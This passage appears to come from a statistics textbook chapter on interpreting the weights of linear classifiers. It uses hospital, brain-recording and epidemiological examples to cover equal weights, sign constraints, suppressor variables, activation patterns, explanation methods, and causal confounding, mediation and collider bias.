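In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed how little the exact weights can matter. He standardised the attributes, gave each the same weight with the sign people would expect, and compared the predictions with those of regressions tested on new cases. For professors' later ratings of graduate students at the University of Oregon, the equal-weight predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.48 and the fitted ones at only 0.38. Fitted weights sometimes predict clearly better, as they did for the 861 psychiatric patients whose data Ganzach later reanalysed, where the correlation was 0.46 with fitted weights and 0.34 with equal weights.

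The hospital's model shows why equal weights do so well. Suppose a second model gives every standardised attribute a weight of 1 or −1, using the cardiologists' signs. If the attributes are uncorrelated, its scores correlate at 0.78 with the fitted model's scores, although the fitted weights vary in size from 0.05 to 0.68. But risk factors tend to occur together. If every pair of attributes correlates at 0.3, once each is coded so that higher values mean more expected risk, the correlation between the two models' scores rises to 0.93. When attributes are more strongly correlated, the scores depend less on how the weight is divided among them.

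Accurate prediction depends mostly on choosing the right attributes and the right signs for their weights, so experts who know the signs can help a lot. For the same reason, good predictions can't confirm the sizes of the weights. If a hospital reports that its classifier is highly accurate and that every weight has the expected sign, this doesn't show whether age should have more than twice the weight of blood pressure.

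### Choosing a model that agrees with the experts

Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against drawing conclusions from a fitted model, since two statisticians could fit the same data equally well and describe nature differently. Rudin treats it as an opportunity, because if many models predict well, some are likely to be simple. By the same reasoning, some are likely to satisfy a doctor. The two positions are compatible, because Breiman was concerned with what a model reveals about the world and Rudin with which model to use.

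The simplest way to get such a model is a *sign constraint*, which makes the fitting program search only among weights with the expected signs. If the hospital requires the weight for exercise to be zero or negative, the program will set it to zero and adjust the other weights slightly. The log-likelihood falls by about half the squared ratio of the unconstrained weight to its standard error, which is ½ × (0.10/0.117)², or 0.37. Even fixing the weight at −0.10 would lower it by only about 1.5. For comparison, a model that predicted an 8% risk for every patient would have a log-likelihood of about −1,115.

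Such a constraint can also improve the estimates. If the true weights have the expected signs, constrained least-squares weights are at least as close to them as unconstrained ones, with distance measured by d′Rd. But if an expected sign is wrong, the constraint keeps the model wrong no matter how much data the hospital collects.

Priors work more gradually, by penalising distance from the expected weights. Suppose the two weights are again 0.3, an expert expects 0.6 and 0, and the prior adds to the squared-error loss 0.05 times the squared distance from the expert's values. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the weights become 0.31 and 0.29. At a correlation of 0.98 they become 0.51 and 0.09, and R-squared falls by less than 0.002. The same prior moves the weights 5% of the way to the expert's values in the first case and 71% in the second, so it produces the most agreement where the data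 constrain the weights least.

Agreement is evidence for an expectation only when agreement would be less likely if the expectation were wrong. Suppose three cardiologists expect the weight for exercise to be negative, and the true weight is either −0.1 or +0.1.

| Fit | Chance of no contradiction if the truth is −0.1 | Chance if the truth is +0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 43 |
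| Standard error 0.12 | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Standard error 0.50 | 58% | 42% | 1.4 |
| Any standard error, sign constrained | 100% | 100% | 1 |

One matching sign is strong evidence when the estimates are precise, but almost no evidence when the standard error is 0.50. If the fit constrains the sign, a match is no evidence at all, because the weight could not have had the opposite sign whatever the patients' records contained. An analyst who drops exercise from the model because its sign looks wrong is also imposing an unwritten constraint. Sign agreement would rise from seven out of eight to seven out of seven, but the cardiologists' knowledge would not have been tested any further.

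The fall in log-likelihood caused by a constraint can still serve as a test, because the data determine its size. A fall of more than about 1.9 is significant at the 5% level. The fall of 0.37 for exercise is far below that, so the records are compatible with the cardiologists' expectation. If the weight had been +0.50, setting it to zero would have lowered the log-likelihood by 9.2, and the hospital would have had good reason to doubt either the expectation or its data.

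The analyst should also test the opposite constraint. Requiring the weight for a parent with early heart disease to be zero or negative would worsen the fit by about 1.5, so the records are compatible with the reverse of what most of the cardiologists expected, and the weight's match with their expectation was weak from the start. A hospital can reasonably use the constrained model for its patients and score the experts against the unconstrained one, as long as it reports both.

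### Errors that agreement can't reveal

A model can lack an important attribute even when the data fix its weights firmly and the weights match what experts expect. *Introduction to Machine Learning* simulates 100,000 cases in which the outcome is 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, with x₁ and x₂ positively correlated. A regression on both attributes gives x₁ a weight of 2.00, but a regression without x₂ gives it 4.00. In both regressions the weight has the positive sign an expert predicted, and the standard error is tiny because there are so many cases, so neither check would reveal that half of the 4.00 is due to x₂.

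An attribute's weight can also have the expected sign because the attribute is a proxy for something else. Suppose the weight for exercise was −0.2, as the cardiologists expected, but the hospital had recorded exercise by asking about gym membership. Richer patients are more likely to belong to a gym and may have fewer heart attacks for other reasons. The weight would look right, but the model would make mistakes in a town where gyms are free, because membership there would be less closely tied to wealth.

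The agreement scores also don't cover the intercept, so a model can match the experts on every sign, rank and range and still give the wrong risk. Suppose the same weights fit a second hospital's patients, but with an intercept lower by 1. A patient there to whom the first hospital's model gives a risk of 12% would have a true risk of about 5%.

Correlations between attributes can also change from one population to another, and then weightings that were interchangeable no longer are. In the earlier example, two attributes each had a true weight of 0.3 and their correlation was 0.98. Replacing those weights with 0.58 and 0.02 keeps the expected positive signs and lowers R-squared by only 0.003. In a population where the two attributes are uncorrelated, the true weights would account for 0.18 of variance, on the original scale. The alternative weights would add 0.157 to the error, losing nearly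 all of the true weights' advantage over predicting the average for everyone.

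## Why a correctly fitted weight can contradict the expert

The hospital's positive weight for exercise could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is larger than the weight. More patients would shrink the standard error but might not produce the negative sign that three cardiologists expected. Even with unlimited cases and perfect records, a classifier can give a negative weight to an attribute that is associated with more disease, or a large weight to one that is unrelated to the outcome. In such cases the weight is correctly fitted, and the expert's experience may also be correct, because the two describe different associations.

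### How a positive association becomes a negative weight

Suppose, using invented figures, that coffee drinking correlates with a measure of heart disease at 0.2, smoking correlates with it at 0.5, and coffee and smoking correlate with each other at 0.6. All three quantities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the earlier formula for converting marginal slopes into weights applies directly to the correlations. It gives coffee a weight of (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.6²) = −0.156 and smoking a weight of (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.594.

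A doctor who has noticed that coffee drinkers have more heart disease is right, even though coffee's weight is negative. Coffee's correlation with smoking is 0.6, and smoking's correlation with the disease is 0.5. If coffee were merely a sign of smoking, its correlation with the disease would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The actual correlation is 0.20, so among people who smoke equally, those who drink more coffee have less disease. The ratio of the two correlations with the disease is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Coffee's weight would be zero if its correlation with smoking equaled this ratio, and it is negative whenever that correlation is higher.

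To check for correlated attributes, analysts often calculate the *variance inflation factor*, 1/(1 − Rⱼ²). This is the factor by which an attribute's correlation with the others multiplies the variance of its weight. Analysts commonly treat values above 5 or 10 as a warning. For coffee the factor is only 1/0.64 = 1.56. With 1,000 people, the standard error of coffee's weight would be about 0.034, so the weight would be more than four standard errors below zero. The factor does not reveal the reversal because it depends only on how the attributes correlate with each other, while the weight's sign also depends on how each attribute correlates with the outcome.

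Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) encountered this problem in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, a study of phrases such as "pick up". They trained logistic classifiers to recognise the word "up" from the internal activity of several models, then regressed the classifiers' scores on how frequent each phrase was and how predictable "up" was after its verb. In one analysis of the speech-recognition model Whisper, frequency had a weight of −0.09 when predictability was left out of the regression and +0.05 when it was included. The two predictors correlated at 0.31, which gave a variance inflation factor of 1.10 but was well above the threshold of 0.17 for a reversal. A parallel analysis used the same phrases, so the correlation and variance inflation factor were the same, but the threshold was 0.41 and frequency kept a negative weight of −0.18.

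The 95% intervals for the −0.09 and the +0.05 both include zero, so this is weak evidence that the sign truly reversed. The study is more useful as an example of how to check for a reversal. The threshold flagged three of the ten analyses that Houghton and colleagues tested. They then compared the weight of frequency when fitted alone with its weight in the joint model. In one of the other two flagged analyses, the weight was positive in both fits, and in the other, neither weight was clearly different from zero. The threshold identifies only possible reversals, so comparing the two fits is necessary to tell whether one occurred.

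### An uninformative channel with twice the weight

An attribute can get the larger weight even if, unlike coffee, it has no association with what the classifier predicts. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) construct such an example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Neuroscientists often train linear classifiers to distinguish two mental states using many channels of brain measurements, and then treat the largest weights as a map of the regions involved. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut the wrong tissue.

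Their example has two channels and two equally common classes. The first channel averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. Within each class, the variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30, which gives a correlation of −0.77. The second channel has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it can't separate them better than chance.

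When both classes have normal distributions with the same covariances, the best possible classifier is linear. Its weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix multiplied by the difference between the class averages, which is (3, 0). The determinant of the matrix is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

w₁ = 3 × 0.15 / 0.063 = 7.14

w₂ = 3 × 0.30 / 0.063 = 14.29

Logistic regression would approach the same weights as the number of cases grew. Only the ratio of the weights affects which class a case receives, so the score can be simplified to x₁ + 2x₂.

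The second channel receives a weight because it helps cancel noise in the first. When noise pushes the first channel up, it usually pushes the second down, so adding twice the second channel to the first removes much of the noise. The gap between the average scores of the two classes stays at 3, but the variance within each class falls from 1.02 to 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42. The share of misclassified cases falls from 6.9% to 1.0%.

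The factor of two comes partly from the units, because the second channel varies much less than the first. Multiplying each weight by its channel's standard deviation across all cases gives standardised weights of 1.81 and 0.77. With only two attributes, one of them unrelated to the outcome, the unrelated one always has the smaller standardised weight. With three, it can have the largest. Suppose two channels each record a signal with a variance of 1, a shared disturbance with a variance of 4 and separate noise with a variance of 1, while a third channel records only the disturbance. The best weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : −2, and multiplying them by the standard deviations gives 2.4, 2.4 and −4, so the channel without any signal has the standardised weight that is largest in size.

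### From weights to activation patterns

A classifier works backwards, from measurements to a class. Haufe and colleagues propose converting it into a forward model, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement:

xⱼ = aⱼ·s + noiseⱼ

Here s is the classifier's score, every quantity has a mean of zero, and the noise is uncorrelated with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with s removes the noise term and leaves

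aⱼ = cov(xⱼ, s) / var(s)

The values a₁ to aₘ form the *activation pattern*. The score is a weighted sum of the attributes, so its covariance with one attribute is a sum, with the same weights, of that attribute's covariances with every attribute, including itself.

For the two channels, the covariances must come from both classes together. The difference between the classes raises the variance of the first channel to 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27 and leaves the other figures unchanged. With weights of 1 and 2,

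cov(x₁, s) = 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

cov(x₂, s) = −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

var(s) = 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67

The activation pattern is therefore (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal.

For coffee and smoking, the same sums give covariances of −0.156 + 0.6 × 0.594 = 0.20 and 0.6 × (−0.156) + 0.594 = 0.50, which are the correlations with heart disease that the example started from. Haufe and colleagues prove that with least squares, the activation pattern is always proportional to each attribute's covariance with the outcome. An analyst could get the same information from one-attribute tables without fitting a classifier. With logistic regression or a penalty, the proportionality is only approximate.

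An expert's expectation should be scored against the activation pattern or a one-attribute table if it describes a marginal association, and against the weights if it describes a conditional association.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 64 channels in a square grid, with a weak signal in two corners and a stronger disturbance that overlapped it in one of them. They fitted classifiers to 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each. The unpenalised weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true map of the signal. The lasso raised this to 0.65 and ridge to 0.76, while the activation patterns reached at least 0.96 whatever the penalty. All the classifiers gave large weights to a corner that contained the disturbance but no signal. Those weights hardly changed between datasets and would have passed a significance test, so neither a penalty nor a small standard error ensures that a channel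 with a large weight contains the signal.

Weights and activation patterns from electrical scalp recordings can be checked against physics, which predicts how a source in the brain will appear at each electrode. Haufe and colleagues used a related linear method to extract five rhythms from the recordings of a resting volunteer. A single source could account for each activation pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, but the correlations for the weights were only 0.27 to 0.56.

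### Relative weights

Judgment researchers had met the same difficulty half a century earlier. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, wanted to measure how much a clinician relied on each piece of information and saw that regression weights could mislead. Hoffman's remedy was to multiply each standardised weight by the attribute's correlation with the judgments and divide by R-squared:

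relative weight of attribute j = wⱼ·rⱼ / R²

The relative weights always add up to 1. The table applies the formula to coffee and smoking, and to an example from Hoffman in which the two attributes correlate at 0.707.

| Attribute | Correlation with the outcome | Standardised weight | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman's first attribute | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.00 |
| Hoffman's second attribute | 0 | −0.566 | 0 |
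| Coffee | 0.2 | −0.156 | −0.12 |
| Smoking | 0.5 | 0.594 | 1.12 |

Hoffman's second attribute has a substantial weight but no correlation with the outcome, so its relative weight is zero. An attribute's relative weight is also zero if its ordinary weight is zero. Hoffman imagines a judge who estimates people's intelligence from their school marks and ignores their fathers' IQ. The fathers' IQ still correlates with the judgments because it correlates with the marks. An activation pattern would therefore include the fathers' IQ, even though its ordinary and relative weights are both zero.

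The method works less well for coffee, because neither its −12% nor smoking's 112% makes sense as a share of the variance. The minus sign is still useful, because a relative weight is negative exactly when the weight and the marginal correlation have opposite signs. A column of relative weights therefore shows every sign reversal.

### Suppressors and checking by experts

Hoffman's second attribute and the second brain channel are both *suppressors*, meaning they help the prediction only by removing noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that suppressors undermine the practice of validating a model by showing an expert its most important attributes.

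Their argument rests on a requirement called the *statistical association property*. A method for scoring the importance of attributes has this property if every attribute with a nonzero score is, on its own, associated with the outcome. This is a minimum requirement, since even a method that gave every attribute a score of zero would meet it. A linear classifier's weights don't have the property, as the second brain channel shows.

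An expert who looks for familiar risk factors among the largest weights is assuming that a large weight means a feature is associated with the outcome. The expert may then reject a good classifier because it gives weight to a feature known to be irrelevant. Conversely, a suppressor can have a large weight every time someone fits the model, and an expert who keeps seeing that weight may wrongly conclude that the suppressor carries information about the outcome. Haufe and colleagues fear that such mistakes could reinforce themselves as people adapt their beliefs to the explanations.

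One of their examples is a disease that depends on blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Suppose that normal blood pressure rises by 0.5 mmHg per year of age, and that the log-odds of the disease rise by 0.04 for every mmHg above the normal level for a person's age. If this excess has the same distribution at all ages, age has no association with the disease. But a classifier that receives only blood pressure and age must subtract the normal rise, so its score is

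score = constant + 0.04 × blood pressure − 0.02 × age

A doctor who knows that the disease is equally common at every age would expect age to have a weight of zero, but would find a weight of −0.2 per ten years.

The doctor might do better if asked which of two patients with a blood pressure of 150 is more likely to have the disease, one aged 40 or one aged 70. Many doctors would choose the 40-year-old, for whom 150 is more unusual, and the formula gives that patient 1.8 times the odds of the 70-year-old. A suppressor has no marginal association with the outcome, but it does have a conditional one. The argument is therefore strongest against experts who only look down a list of weights, and weaker against written answers to conditional questions like those on the cardiologists' sheet. Conditional questions are still hard to answer. Six of Ganzach's 29 clinicians got a sign wrong with only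 a few correlated scales to consider.

Suppressors also complicate checks for discrimination. Suppose men and women are equally able on average, but a biased test gives women 5 points too few. A hiring classifier could add 5 points for women to recover each applicant's ability. Gender would have a large weight, yet the average score would be the same for men and women. Haufe and colleagues therefore say that a nonzero weight on a protected attribute doesn't show whether the model exploits that attribute or removes its influence.

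They make the same criticism of models that are readable by design, including linear ones. These models are still faithful in Rudin's sense, but someone who can read every weight may misunderstand why a weight is there.

### Which explanation methods credit a suppressor

Many people examine models with explanation methods that don't use the weights directly. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) applied a range of these methods to the best possible linear classifier for a two-channel problem like the one above. They derived a formula for the importance each method gives to the uninformative channel. The table lists most of their results.

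| Method | What it calculates | Credits the suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Change in the score per unit of the attribute | Yes |
| Removal | Loss of accuracy when the weight becomes zero | Yes |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy after shuffling the attribute's values among cases | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | Average score at each value of the attribute, with the other attributes distributed as in the whole data | Yes |
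| LIME | Weights of a linear model fitted around one case | Yes |
| SHAP | Each attribute's share of one prediction | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to a case that would change its class | Yes |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of the attribute with the score | No |
| M-plot | Average score among cases that have a given value of the attribute | No |
| FIRM | How much the average in the M-plot varies | No |

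The M-plot and the partial dependence plot treat the other attributes differently. A partial dependence plot for the second brain channel changes that channel while the first keeps its usual distribution, so the score rises by 2 per unit. In an M-plot, the first channel changes along with the second, as it does in the data, and their effects on the score cancel.

The methods that give the suppressor no credit all use the correlations in the data, but one version of SHAP also uses them and still credits the suppressor. Among methods that divide up R-squared, those that use the weights of one fitted model, such as Hoffman's relative weights, give the suppressor nothing, while those that refit the model for every combination of attributes and average the gains give it a share. In Hoffman's example, the suppressor adds nothing to R-squared when it is added first and raises it from 0.16 to 0.32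 when it is added second, so it gets an average of 0.08, or a quarter of the total.

Researchers often use removal and permutation to test whether an explanation is faithful. For the two brain channels, setting the second weight to zero raises the error rate from 1.0% to 6.9%, and shuffling the second channel raises it to 11.9%, so an explanation that called this channel important would pass either test. Wilming and colleagues see this as a failure of the tests. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, however, the tests give the right result, because the classifier relies on the second channel. The disagreement is about whether "important" should mean contributing to the classifier's calculation or being informative about the outcome.

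Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors will rarely be completely unrelated to the outcome. When an attribute carries a little information about the outcome and also removes noise, there is no agreed figure for its importance.

Researchers have extended activation patterns to nonlinear models. Haufe and colleagues describe PatternGAM, which applies the idea to additive models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which explains single predictions of any model. It first fits a linear model around the case, as LIME does. It then regresses each attribute on the linear model's score across real training cases, giving more influence to those near the case. The result is an activation pattern for that neighbourhood.

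In their worked example, x₁ contains a signal s₁ plus a disturbance d, x₂ contains a second signal s₂ minus d, and x₃ contains only d. The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so the best classifier uses the product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). For a case with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 1, the local linear weights are proportional to 3, 1 and −2. The third is a suppressor's weight, because the covariance of x₃ with the local score is the variance of d multiplied by 3 − 1 − 2, which is zero, provided that correlations near this case match those in the whole dataset. The example also shows a limit of the statistical association property. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is associated with the class on its own, so a method with the property would have to assign them zero importance too, even though they are informative in combination.

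Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images, where they knew which pixels contained the signal. It clearly outperformed the other methods on most of the non-linear tasks, but simple edge-detection filters did as well or better when the shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise. The researchers had also tuned each method's settings to match the known answers on a separate set of images, which isn't possible with real data that lack such answers. PatternLocal needs enough training cases similar to the one it explains, and each attribute must mean the same thing in all of them.

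### Reasons to keep using the weights

A suppressor's weight is still faithful to the classifier. The score in the example is x₁ + 2x₂, whether or not the second channel is related to the classes. Suppose the sensor for that channel gets stuck at 0.5. The channel then adds a constant 1 to every score, and the classifier misclassifies 31% of the lower class as the higher one. An engineer who had only the activation pattern of (1, 0) might have thought this sensor could fail without doing any harm.

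The activation pattern describes the data, but it can be a poor description of how a classifier uses them. For example, a second classifier with weights of 1 and 0 ignores the second channel. The covariances with its score are 3.27 and −0.30, so its activation pattern is (1, −0.09). The −0.09 looks small only because of the units. The second channel's correlation with the score is −0.43, even though the classifier does not use that channel and the channel is unrelated to the class. Haufe and colleagues recognise that if the score still contains noise, channels that share the noise will appear in the pattern, so they advise considering the classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

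Suppressors with large weights may also be uncommon. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) objected that Haufe and colleagues' examples were specific cases with weak signals. They divided five minutes of recordings from electrodes in one resting epilepsy patient's brain into trials of two imaginary conditions. Then they added an artificial signal to one condition, varying its strength and the number of channels containing it (from 2 to all 38). They trained two kinds of linear classifier in each setting and checked whether channels without the signal had high weights.

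Channels without the signal sometimes ranked highly when the signal was weak, but not when it was strong. In most settings, such a channel was unlikely to be among the ten highest. Tests of one channel at a time also produced false positives, so they are not a perfect standard for judging the weights. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that the weights can sometimes be trusted as a guide to where the signal is.

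"Most settings" here means most of the combinations of signal strength and spread that Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda simulated, and real recordings may be distributed differently across those combinations. In many of the settings, more than half the channels carried the signal, which left few irrelevant channels that could rank highly. They report that only 2% to 20% of channels typically respond to a given condition in real recordings of this kind. All the noise also came from one patient, so the correlations that create suppressors never varied. The study shows that a large weight on an irrelevant attribute isn't inevitable, but a hospital can't use it to work out how likely one is in its own data. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say that it isn't straightforward to know which of their settings a real problem resembles.

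### Diagnosing a surprising weight

Suppose the hospital now collects data on ten times as many patients and the weight for exercise is still +0.10. Its standard error is about 0.037, so chance is now a poor explanation. The analyst can check the other possible causes in the order below, starting with the quickest. The expert's error comes last because it is credible only after the analyst has ruled out the others.

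| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coding error | Follow the attribute from the original record to the fitted column, including units, reference category, missing values and the outcome's code | Correcting the code removes the surprise |
| 2. Sampling error | Calculate a confidence interval or refit on bootstrap samples | The interval includes values the expert would accept |
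| 3. Correlated attributes | Fit the attribute alone, then add the others one at a time | The sign is as expected at first and reverses when a particular attribute joins |
| 4. Suppression | Check the marginal association, then refit without the attribute and test on new cases | There is no association alone, but accuracy falls without the attribute and another weight shrinks |
| 5. Fault in the data | Read individual records and refit separately by clinic, year and method of recording | The surprise comes from one source or period |
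| 6. Mistaken expert | Put the conditional question again, ask for the evidence behind the answer and repeat the fit on independent data | The weight recurs in sound data and the expert's evidence concerns something else |

Some of the weights that match expectations should go through the same checks, because a coding error can also produce the expected sign, and an analyst who investigates only surprises will miss it.

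The other weights help with the first check. If the hospital had reversed the code for the outcome, all eight weights would have the wrong sign. Only exercise does, so the analyst should look at that column, where 1 might mean "no regular exercise". If the column is coded correctly, the analyst can turn to the confidence interval for the exercise weight, which runs from 0.03 to 0.17 and so excludes the negative weight that three cardiologists expected.

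Next, the analyst fits exercise alone and gets a weight of −0.25. Adding age changes it to −0.10, and adding blood pressure and cholesterol changes it to +0.08. The marginal association therefore has the expected sign, and the correlated attributes account for the reversal. Exercise is not a suppressor in the strict sense, because a suppressor would have a weight near zero on its own and would change another attribute's weight when added. In the example with two brain channels, adding the second channel raises the first channel's weight from 2.94 to 7.14.

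If the cardiologists had been thinking of the marginal association, the investigation could stop there, with both the classifier and the experts correct. But their sheet asked about two people who differed only in exercise, and three of them still expected a negative weight. The reversal explains where the plus sign came from without explaining why they were wrong about it. (Two of the five had expected zero because exercise works mainly through the other attributes, and whether a model should include such attributes is a question about causes.)

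The analyst therefore refits the model clinic by clinic and finds that the positive weight comes from a single clinic. Its records show that staff entered "yes" for exercise whenever a doctor had advised the patient to exercise, and doctors gave this advice mostly to patients with early symptoms. Without that clinic, the weight is −0.08. The hospital should correct the records and refit the model. Forcing the weight to be zero or negative would leave the faulty records in the data, where they could distort other weights.

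If every clinic had shown the same positive weight and the records had been sound, the cardiologists' expectation would have been the most likely source of the disagreement. The analyst could then have asked each cardiologist what the expectation was based on. A cardiologist who cited studies comparing people who exercise with people who don't, without adjusting for blood pressure or cholesterol, would have had good evidence about the marginal association but little about the conditional one. If the weight had also been clearly positive in a second hospital's data, the cardiologists would have had reason to change their minds about the conditional association.

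## When a weight may be read as a cause

The two cardiologists who expected exercise to have a weight of zero could still believe that exercise prevents heart attacks, mainly by changing other attributes in the model, such as blood pressure. Whether a weight measures an attribute's effect depends on how the attributes affect one another, and you can't tell that from the fitted weights.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

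Epidemiologists show such relationships in a *causal diagram*, where an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. The *exposure* is the attribute whose effect is in question. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (Watson, Glass and Petito, 2025) describes three basic ways another attribute can relate to an exposure and an outcome.

| Role | Diagram | Example | What adding it to the model does |
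|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | exposure ← confounder → outcome | Older women in Whickham smoked less and died sooner | Removes a spurious association |
| Mediator | exposure → mediator → outcome | Exercise lowers blood pressure, which lowers the risk of a heart attack | Removes part of the effect |
| Collider | exposure → collider ← outcome | Smoking and lung disease both cause coughing | Creates a spurious association |

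Colliders are the least intuitive of these. Suppose that 240 of 1,200 smokers have a lung disease, compared with 100 of 900 non-smokers. The odds are 0.25 and 0.125, so smoking has a weight of 0.69. A clinic then trains its classifier only on people with a cough. Among the smokers, 216 of the sick and 384 of the healthy have a cough, compared with 80 of the sick and 80 of the healthy among the non-smokers. In the clinic's data, 36% of smokers and 50% of non-smokers have the disease, so smoking gets a weight of −0.58. Smoking explains many of the smokers' coughs, which makes a cough weaker evidence of disease in a smoker.

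The clinic's choice of whom to include created the same bias that putting coughing into its model would have. Watson and colleagues give the example of a study of depression and mental decline in which both conditions make people more likely to miss the follow-up visit.

They also point out that all three structures can produce the same regression coefficient. An analyst therefore has to draw the causal arrows from knowledge of the subject, because the correlations don't determine them.

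### A weight of 0.1 for an effect of 0.5

Suppose that raising X by one unit raises M by 0.8, that raising M by one unit raises Y by 0.5, and that X also raises Y directly by 0.1. With no confounding, the *total effect* of X on Y is

0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5

A linear regression of Y on both X and M gives X a weight of 0.1. This is its *direct effect*, the part that doesn't pass through M. A regression on X alone gives 0.5, the total effect. An expert who knows from experiments that one unit of X raises Y by 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the first model underrates X by a factor of five. If the direct effect were −0.1 and the effect through M stayed the same, the total effect would be 0.3, and even the sign of the weight would seem wrong.

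Direct effects are also easier to get wrong. Suppose that an unrecorded attribute U, unrelated to X and with a standard deviation of 1, raises M by 0.6 and Y by 0.5 per unit, and that M has a variance of 1 among cases with the same X. The regression on X and M now gives M a weight of 0.8 and X a weight of −0.14, although the direct effect of X is still +0.1. This happens because X and U both raise M, which makes M a collider, so among cases with the same M, those with a high X tend to have a low U. The regression on X alone still gives the correct total effect of 0.5.

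Watson and colleagues describe a similar problem in estimating how low birth weight affects inflammation at age 21. Adult body-mass index may transmit part of the effect, and childhood hardship may influence both body-mass index and inflammation, so they advise leaving body-mass index out of the model. For the same reason, a hospital that wanted the total effect of exercise would have to refit its model without blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. In logistic regression, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only approximately, because of non-collapsibility.

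### The Table 2 fallacy

The second table of a medical paper often lists the adjusted odds ratio of every attribute in a model. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) gave its name to the mistake of interpreting all these ratios as the same kind of effect.

Their example is a logistic regression that predicts stroke within ten years from HIV infection, smoking and age. They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the chance of HIV infection, and that all three affect the risk of stroke. The weight for HIV is then a total effect, because smoking and age are its confounders and the model includes both. The weight for smoking is only a direct effect, since it omits any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. The weight for age omits any effect age has on stroke through smoking or HIV.

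Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke. The weight for HIV remains correct, because the unmeasured cause is connected to HIV only through smoking. The weight for smoking now includes some of the unmeasured cause's effect. The weight for age is also biased, because smoking is a collider between age and the unmeasured cause. A regression on age alone would avoid that bias but give no weight for HIV, so no single set of attributes suits all three weights. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page from the causal-diagram tool DAGitty, concludes that usually at most one coefficient in a model is a total effect.

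Green and Popham (2019), in *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position*, show how much this can matter. They used data on 1,248 people aged 35 in the west of Scotland, 5.9% of whom described their health as poor. They assumed that education affects occupation and that both affect income. The table gives the logarithms of their odds ratios for poor health.

| Attribute | Weight with all three in the model | Weight adjusted only for confounders |
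|---|---|---|
| Low education | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Manual occupation | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Low income | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Education has the smallest weight in the joint model but the largest total effect. An expert who ranked education first would therefore agree with the total effects but not with the joint-model weights in the left-hand column. However, the order of the total effects depends on the assumed causal diagram. If income came first and affected education, the total effects would be 0.91 for income and 0.36 for education. The intervals are also wide and overlap, because only about 74 people reported poor health.

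Researchers disagree about what to do with the remaining weights. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, advises against reporting them. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, would keep them as conditional associations, which were useful early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors knew little about who was at risk. Conditional associations are enough for comparing weights with experts' answers to conditional questions. If the experts were asked about causes, each attribute needs its own model.

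### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

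*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma may notice breathing trouble sooner and reach a doctor faster, and hospitals probably admitted many of them straight to intensive care.

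The logistic regression had learned the same pattern. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found it again when they fitted an additive model with some interactions to data on 14,199 patients. The earlier project's most accurate models were neural networks, and the researchers assumed that these had learned the pattern too but could not check. They decided not to use the networks on patients, mainly because the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed.

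Good care can reverse the sign of a weight, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that, within each group, hospitals choose patients for intensive care regardless of how ill they are.

| Patients | Deaths without intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Share given intensive care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 8% | 90% | 9.2% |
| No asthma | 12% | 5% | 20% | 10.6% |

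Patients with asthma do worse than other patients at either level of care, but better overall. A classifier that has no attribute for level of care gives asthma a weight of −0.16. Among patients without intensive care, the weight would be +0.61, which is closer to what a doctor needs to know before sending someone home. Testing the classifier on new patients from the same hospitals wouldn't expose the problem, because those patients would have received the same care.

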